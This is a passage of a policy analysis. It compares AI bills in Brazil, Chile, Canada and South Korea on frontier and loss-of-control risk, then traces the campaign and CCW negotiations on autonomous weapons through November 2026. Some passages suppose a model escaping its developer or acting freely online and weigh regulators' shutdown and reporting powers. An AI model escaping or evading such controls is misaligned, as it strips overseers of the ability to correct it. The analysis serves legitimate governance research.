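The list of harms in the Brazilian column comes from Article 31, which covers generative AI. The similarities elsewhere, particularly in the rule on how a model is supplied, are too specific to be coincidental.

By the time Brazil's Senate voted, the EU had replaced the European Parliament's article with rules on systemic risk. Brazil's bill adopted the term "systemic risk" but kept the duties from the earlier article. It therefore has no equivalent of the EU's compulsory adversarial testing or the EU's specific duty to secure the most capable models. The EU's final version would have been a better template for a country concerned about loss of control.

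Brazil also had no obvious place for the EU's most explicit warnings, which are in a recital, because Brazilian statutes do not normally have recitals. A drafter who copied only the EU's articles would have omitted the references to control and self-copying without deciding to.

### What the Brazilian regulator could do

The bill gives the national data protection authority, the ANPD, the job of coordinating other regulators and supervising any industry without its own regulator. Sanctions under the bill include fines of up to R$50 million per infringement, or 2% of a company's turnover in Brazil, and suspension of a system's development, supply or operation.

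Under Article 50, the authority may also take "preventive measures" before it has finished an investigation if there is a well-founded fear that a company could cause irreparable harm. The article nearly passes the test for functional content, since it identifies a regulator, the companies the regulator can act against and a step it can take before harm occurs. The article doesn't specify whether these measures include an immediate shutdown, but the authority would have a good argument that they do.

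The exclusion for research limits this power. The law does not apply while a company trains a model on isolated computers. It does apply to testing in real conditions, so it would probably cover a developer that let an unreleased model act freely on the internet. But developers have to meet the special duties for general-purpose systems before a commercial release, so a company that kept its strongest model for internal use would avoid them.

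The text is also inconsistent about development. The exclusion covers development, but the text also bans developing prohibited systems and includes suspending development among its sanctions. Gomes wrote in November that the law mainly regulated the use and application of AI, but in the same opinion he rejected amendments that would have removed design and development from its scope. He called their inclusion part of a delicate balance.

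If a model escaped, the company would have to report a serious security incident to the relevant regulator, which could order the company to reverse or reduce the effects. Article 42 mentions danger to life and interruptions to critical infrastructure. The regulator would first have to set the deadline for reporting and decide what counts as serious.

### The ban on autonomous weapons

The filed bill did not ban autonomous weapons; the Senate added the ban during its revisions. A preliminary version already covered these weapons in May 2024, when a group of rights organisations called its provisions on them "surprisingly permissive" in comments published by Direitos na Rede (2024), a Brazilian digital rights coalition. At that point, the general list of prohibited systems covered only implementation and use. By December it also covered development, and the bill banned AI in any system that,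 once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Neither of Gomes's two late opinions attributes the ban to a senator.

The Brazilian bill's ban on autonomous weapons would have little effect on the battlefield, because the bill does not apply to systems developed and used "solely and exclusively" for national defence. The Câmara dos Deputados' outline of the bill includes both rules without explaining how they fit together. On the most natural reading, the police could not use an autonomous armed drone but the army could. A manufacturer that sold the same drone to both could not rely on the exemption.

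### Chile

Chile's government introduced its AI bill in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it to the Senate in October 2025. The bill aims to promote AI that serves people and respects democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts uses by risk and bans some, including subliminal manipulation and social scoring. Companies classify their own systems without prior approval.

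Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment, in 2023, and the government drew on it when preparing the Chilean bill. The government's text contained principles of human oversight and technical safety, but no rules on frontier models, no separate duties for general-purpose models and no definition of systemic risk. It also excluded national defence and most research before release.

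That is a reasonable choice for a country with no frontier developer. The bill's principles might support restricting the use of a foreign model in Chile, but they set no threshold for when officials should do so.

### Canada

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was only partly a rights-based text. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. The act's stated purposes were to set common rules for trade in AI systems and to prohibit conduct that could seriously harm people. The preamble to C-27 referred to international human rights law.

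The original version regulated "high-impact" systems, which the government would define later, and had no specific provisions for general-purpose AI systems. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments that covered such systems. They defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including some that its developers had not considered.

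Under the amendments, a developer would have had to assess the potential harm from foreseeable uses before making such a system available. It would also have had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that those measures worked, and describe the system's abilities and limits in plain language. The amendments did not use a computing threshold or a concept of systemic risk to separate frontier models from ordinary ones.

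Champagne presented the amendments partly as a way to align Canada with the EU and other countries. In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio warned the committee that AI more capable than people could escape human control, and urged Parliament to act quickly. The minister had already proposed his amendments by then, so Bengio's testimony cannot have prompted them.

One provision of the original act could have worked well against a dangerous product, because it allowed the minister to act before harm occurred. The minister could order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created "a serious risk of imminent harm". However, "imminent" would have been difficult to prove for a model that might escape at some unknown time, and the power applied to use rather than training.

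The act defined harm as harm to individuals, such as physical injury or economic loss. Critics objected that this ignored damage to communities and democracy. The definition matters less for catastrophic risk, since mass deaths would still count as harm to individuals.

The bill lapsed before becoming law when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. The amendments were still before the committee. The lapse had nothing to do with a dispute over catastrophic risk, so it is not evidence for or against the dilution claim.

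### South Korea's computing threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the least rights-centred of the four and the only one in force. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It aims to protect people's rights and dignity, but also to strengthen the country's competitiveness, and much of it is about supporting the AI industry. Companies need only "endeavour" to assess the effects of high-impact AI on fundamental rights. Unlike the Brazilian and Chilean bills, the act has no list of prohibited uses.

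Article 32, on safety, is firmer. It covers AI systems whose developers used more than a certain amount of computing power to train them, and the government's decree sets this at 10²⁶ calculations. The company responsible must:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
2. set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents
3. give the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT

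The main advantage of this approach is that the duties apply without anyone having to show that a model threatens a particular right. A developer can estimate the amount of computing in advance, and the ministry can ask for the figures. By contrast, a Brazilian developer would first have to decide whether its model could significantly affect fundamental rights.

The computing threshold is crude, however. It is ten times the EU's, and the decree lets the ministry narrow the group of covered systems further by considering how advanced and risky they are. When the act took effect, officials said no existing model met the criteria. A model trained with less computing could also be dangerous if its developers had found more efficient ways to train it. And because the threshold depends on computing already used, a developer might have no duties until training was nearly complete, which would be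 too late to prevent a model from escaping earlier.

Enforcement is weak too. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer would worry much more about losing access to the Korean market or bad publicity than about the fine.

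South Korea's act places less emphasis on rights, but it does not name catastrophe or loss of control. The weaker emphasis did leave room for safety duties with a clear trigger, which are the part of the act most relevant to frontier developers. South Korea's human rights commission urged parliament to be cautious about suspending companies' obligations.

### The four texts compared

| | How the text defines large-scale risk | Catastrophe or loss of control named? | Who is bound | Status |
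|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Senate text | "Systemic risk": significant impact on fundamental rights | No | Developers, distributors and organisations that deploy AI | Awaiting the Chamber committee's report in August 2026 |
| Chile, government text | No definition of systemic risk | No | Providers, deployers and others who supply AI | Sent to the Senate in October 2025 |
| Canada, with the 2023 amendments | No definition of systemic risk | No | Mainly companies that develop, supply or manage AI | Lapsed in January 2025 |
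| South Korea | Training above 10²⁶ calculations, with further criteria | No | Companies that develop AI or offer products based on it | In force since January 2026 |

### Rights reasoning or borrowing

These provisions have mixed origins, which a bill's rights-based label does not reliably indicate. Brazil's duties for general-purpose models came largely from Europe, and Canada's amendments were partly an attempt to keep up with Europe. South Korea's training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations differs from the EU's but matches those in California's SB 53 and the American executive order of October 2023, which President Biden issued partly on national security grounds. Little of the content aimed specifically at the most capable models seems to have come from rights reasoning.

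In its 2025 explanation of the prohibited list in Brazil's AI bill, the coalition Direitos na Rede argues that some systems are so harmful to fundamental rights that no potential benefit can outweigh the damage. It regards the list as open to additions. The coalition was explaining the bans already in the bill, but the same reasoning would support a ban on AI that its developers cannot control.

The Brazilian record is also mixed evidence for the dilution claim. As the claim predicts, the definition of systemic risk became narrower when drafters put it in terms of rights. But the jurists' original bill protected rights more and also did more to address irreversible harm. Its clause on final human decisions came from UNESCO's rights-based recommendation, and Gomes's more business-friendly version left it out. The Chamber could restore that clause and the rule on speculative evidence, and add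 threats to life and public safety to the definition of systemic risk, without making the bill less rights-based.

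## Human rights arguments in the campaign against autonomous weapons

Brazil's bill would ban autonomous weapons but probably leave the army free to use them. Human rights organisations have campaigned since 2012 for an international rule that would bind armies too. Their campaign is the longest-running test of human rights arguments on a high-stakes AI concern. Governments have discussed its demands for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding rule. They have negotiated a text that is more specific about keeping control of an AI system than UNESCO's recommendation or the Council of Europe's convention, but it hardly draws on human rights law.

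### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. A drone sent to a valley to attack any tank it recognises is autonomous in this sense, but a drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire is not. Warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980, and these cause little controversy. The dispute is mainly about weapons that target people or search a wide area where civilians may be present.

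Governments did not agree on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems until September 2026. The legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives it as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator. An expert group wrote the description under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the CCW as a 1980 framework treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Each of its five protocols covers one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers.

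### How the campaign's framing changed

*Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012 by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, called for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. It relied mainly on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, rather than human rights law. Humanitarian law requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could make either judgement. It also feared that robots would make wars easier to start and that nobody would answer for the robots' mistakes.

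In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, presented a report to the Human Rights Council that treated these weapons as a threat to the right to life. He called on every state to halt testing, production and use until governments agreed on rules. He argued that machines should not have power over life and death because they lack both morality and mortality. Although he framed the report around rights, he also raised wider dangers, including that the weapons could be hacked, make it easier to go to war, or be used by governments against their own people.

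Six months later, the CCW's members agreed to discuss the subject. The timing suggests that a human rights body helped put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda, although campaigners were also lobbying the CCW's members directly.

In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), again written with the Harvard clinic, Human Rights Watch developed the rights argument much further and covered policing as well as war. It argued that autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and conflict with human dignity and non-discrimination. For example, protesters might stay at home if they expected to meet armed machines, and the machines would need a great deal of surveillance data to recognise people.

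Human Rights Watch returned to the humanitarian case when it addressed the CCW's members. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the November conference, warned chiefly that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

### Dignity, life and accountability

The dignity argument is that killing people with an autonomous weapon violates their dignity, because the machine treats a person as a pattern of heat, shape and movement and cannot understand what a death means. On this argument, even a weapon that never missed and killed only enemy soldiers would do so.

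Critics reply that an artillery shell doesn't understand death either, and that a soldier might care more about a smaller chance of dying than about the dignity of how the decision is made. A person decides where to aim a shell, which weakens the first point. Landmines are a closer comparison because nobody chooses their victims, and most states have banned landmines that target people. The second point is harder to answer if autonomous weapons turn out to kill fewer people by mistake.

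The right to life strengthens the case against autonomous weapons most outside war. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, so an officer has to judge whether a man with a knife is attacking, surrendering or confused. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for humanitarian law, says autonomous weapons would probably break this rule if police used them against people. In war, however, whether a killing violates the right to life depends largely on humanitarian law, which usually lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat.

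The third argument is about accountability. Nobody can punish a machine. A commander may not be guilty of a crime if the weapon did something unforeseeable, and the programmer may not have known where the army would use it. Victims could then have no remedy. Stop Killer Robots told governments in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have "meaningful human control" over the weapon. Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Other governments see a gap, because that law binds states and individuals but cannot bind machines.

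All three arguments concern how a particular person dies and who is accountable for the death. None depends on the number of victims, so they give little direct guidance about weapons that are dangerous mainly because someone could use a million of them.

### What AI researchers added from 2015

AI and robotics researchers added an argument about scale in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in July 2015. They expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because manufacturers could mass-produce them without rare materials. They also expected terrorists and dictators to eventually buy the weapons on the black market, and warned that someone could use them to kill a particular ethnic group.

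Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, regards autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction because a small group could use them to kill a million people if it could afford enough of them. Doing the same with rifles would take a large army, which would have to be recruited, fed and persuaded to obey. In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones kill politicians and students.

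Another argument was that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict too fast for people to control. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, warned in 2016 of a "flash war", in which one side's weapons would react to a movement by the other's, which would react in turn, and serious fighting could break out before any officer understood the cause. He compared it with the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices plunging within minutes. Nobody has the authority to stop two rival armies' weapons in the way that a stock exchange can suspend trading.

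A fault or a hack can also put a weapon outside its operator's control. Most such accidents would not be loss of control in the strict sense, because a small drone runs out of power within hours and its operator can regain control. They could still lead to catastrophe, particularly if a skirmish between autonomous systems drew in nuclear-armed states.

### Why the two coalitions could share a demand

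| Argument | Would more accurate weapons help? | Would human approval of each target help? |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | No | Yes |
| Right to life | Partly | Yes, if the person has time to judge |
| Accountability | Partly | Yes |
| Cheap mass killing | No, they could make selective killing easier | Yes, because each attack would need a person's attention |
| Escalation | Only a little | Yes, because it would slow both sides down |

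Human approval helps with every problem in the table, so people with quite different fears could campaign together. The researchers' 2015 letter ended by calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British disarmament group Article 36 had introduced two years earlier. Stop Killer Robots later hosted a screening of *Slaughterbots* for diplomats in Geneva.

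By 2026 the two groups were working closely together. The Future of Life Institute, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and six governments were among the sponsors of a New York forum where ministers called for treaty negotiations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president had combined the two sets of arguments in a joint appeal that August. They warned that the weapons could proliferate beyond control and that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

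The coalitions differ most over accuracy and policing. Making a weapon highly accurate removes much of the humanitarian objection to it but does not address the objection based on dignity. To the researchers, an accurate weapon could be worse than a crude one because it would let an attacker kill only members of one group. The 2015 letter was also narrower than the campaign's demands. It concerned offensive weapons, and its signatories thought AI could make battlefields safer in other ways. Human Rights Watch objects to police robots as well as military ones.

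### "Meaningful human control" in the expert group's text

In negotiations, governments replaced the phrase with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the American military's own requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The new wording lets a military argue that very little control is appropriate in some places, such as the open sea. This flexibility has a sensible basis, since a weapon that attacks warships far from any civilian needs less supervision than one in a city.

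The expert group's mandate also left open whether the rules it wrote would be binding. In 2023 the CCW's members asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. He said the group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

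Several provisions changed along the way:

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons without adequate human control | Use prohibited (November 2024) | Control "is needed" and states "should" ensure it (December 2025) |
| Predictable, reliable and traceable behaviour | Some agreed wording missing (by January 2026) | Required (July 2026) |
| Targets | Restricted to "military objects" (December 2025) | Restriction removed (July 2026) |
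| Loss of life | Not part of the main definition (December 2025) | Part of the definition (September 2026) |

The first change, which weakened a provision on human control, is the most serious. The November 2024 version prohibited states from using weapons that operated without context-appropriate human control, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, the ban had become a recommendation. In January 2026 one delegation still wanted to prohibit weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

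The restriction on targets protected civilians from strikes on objects that had stopped being military targets. A tank is a military object by nature, but a bus is a legitimate target only while it carries troops. If it has gone back to carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon arrives, the weapon may not detect the change. The ICRC asked governments to restore the restriction. It also asked for a ban on weapons designed or used to target people, which the July draft did not contain. That ban would have done more than any other proposal to satisfy both coalitions, because small weapons that target people are the most suited to mass killing.

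In September the text became weaker again. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, but did not list them. In den Bosch said the final elements still required control and human judgement and specified how people should exercise them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted report as a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress made.

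### Mass use and escalation

The December 2025 version is a good test of how much of the danger this approach can cover, because the group had provisionally agreed on its detailed measures. These went well beyond the decision to kill. States were to limit an operation's duration and area, the types of target, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. Weapons were not to change their mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Operators had to be able to deactivate the weapons in time, or the weapons had to be able to disable themselves.

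These last two measures are functional content on loss of control, because they identify the weapon, the state responsible for it and a step the state should take beforehand. UNESCO's recommendation also opposes ceding life-and-death decisions to AI, but it contains nothing as practical. However, the two measures were recommendations and applied only to weapons. They would not cover a commercial model that escaped from its developer and broke into a military network, or software that advised a president to launch nuclear missiles.

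The limit is harder to apply to mass use. Suppose an army releases 10,000 small drones to attack soldiers around a city, and each drone can strike once. If each drone is a separate weapon system, it makes only one attack and easily satisfies the limit. If the whole swarm is one system, the army must limit the total number of attacks, though the text sets no figure. The definition covers a combination of "one or more weapons", which supports the second reading. But EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination that counts as the system may change during an operation. The army would then have some freedom to choose the more convenient reading.

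Neither reading restricts how many drones the army may own. The text's ban on manufacturing and stockpiling covered only weapons that cannot be used lawfully. A cheap, accurate drone that attacks people can be used lawfully against soldiers, so a factory could keep producing millions. The text also prohibited attacks on civilians, which would cover the ethnic massacre that the 2015 letter warned about. But such attacks are already illegal, and the researchers mainly wanted to keep murderers from getting the weapons.

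The text covers escalation only indirectly. It requires commanders to anticipate and limit the effects of their own weapons, as humanitarian law does in an attack, but not to anticipate or limit the reactions of the enemy's weapons. Time limits and deactivation would help stop a flash war if somebody noticed it soon enough. The words "escalation", "human rights" and "dignity" do not appear in the December text. The closest it comes to mentioning dignity is in the phrases "the principles of humanity" and "ethical considerations".

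### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly has been more willing to name these dangers. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, a non-binding text from 2023, expressed concern in the preamble about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation to armed groups. The resolution also affirmed that human rights law applies to the weapons, so it included both the researchers' arguments and those of the rights groups.

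Support has been wide throughout. The Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly, approved the 2023 resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions; a second in 2024 by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions; and a third in 2025 by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. In the preamble to the third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states called the rolling text "a significant milestone". On 29 October 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 163 votes in favour of the latest resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

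The United States voted for the first resolution and against the third. The third was not markedly more demanding, but the American government had changed between the votes. This is one reason to think that states' interests matter more than how the issue is framed.

### The November 2026 review conference

Many governments arrived in Geneva in November ready to negotiate a treaty. A year earlier, 42 countries had called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 supported using the group's work as that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, instead proposed a draft by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks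 to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The CCW works by consensus, so each of its 128 members has a veto. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

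*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a decision that became weaker almost hour by hour. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By the last night this had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and are supposed to develop the new rules within two years.

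Nothing in this process is binding yet, though existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement", and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

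Human rights language had little to do with the weakening. The delegates spent their last night arguing about whether to negotiate and whether the result would bind them, and a national security argument would have met the same veto.

### Whether human rights arguments did the work

A sceptic could argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons was never really a human rights campaign. *Losing Humanity* rested on the law of war, the negotiations took place under an arms treaty, and many of the campaigners had also worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs. The sceptic would be mostly right about the content of the rolling text, whose main provisions restate or apply humanitarian law.

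Rights organisations and rights bodies started the campaign, helped to get the subject onto the UN's agenda through Heyns's report, and kept attention on policing, which humanitarian law does not cover outside armed conflict. In August 2026 the ICRC, whose expertise is in the law of war, cited human rights law as one reason to ban weapons that target people. This supports the modest claim that rights language can bring a concern to governments' attention, with other law then supplying most of the rules. It is weaker support for the claim that rights language does this for catastrophic risk, because the arguments about mass killing and escalation came mostly from AI researchers and defence analysts.

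The other objection is that a weapon is far easier to ban than a general technology. Armies are the main buyers of weapons, and a ban would do little harm to the civilian economy, whereas a frontier model may be useful to millions of people. There are also precedents for banning weapons. The CCW's members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely in combat.

Autonomy is harder to ban than a laser weapon because it is mostly software. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack today may not need it after an update, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. Verifying a limit on autonomous weapons would therefore raise some of the same problems as verifying a limit on frontier AI. Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons after more than ten years of talks, so rights campaigners seeking binding limits on commercial AI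 should expect to need at least as long, unless an accident changes governments' minds.

The campaigners' next step may be to leave the CCW. The Future of Life Institute concluded in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "We must take the issue elsewhere". Supporters of the landmine and cluster bomb treaties succeeded this way, and the General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by a majority vote. A new treaty could also cover policing and include the ban on targeting people, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. The landmine treaty discouraged some countries that never signed it from using landmines, partly because their use became shameful. Shame would restrain a military less if it believed its rival's machines could react faster than its own officers.
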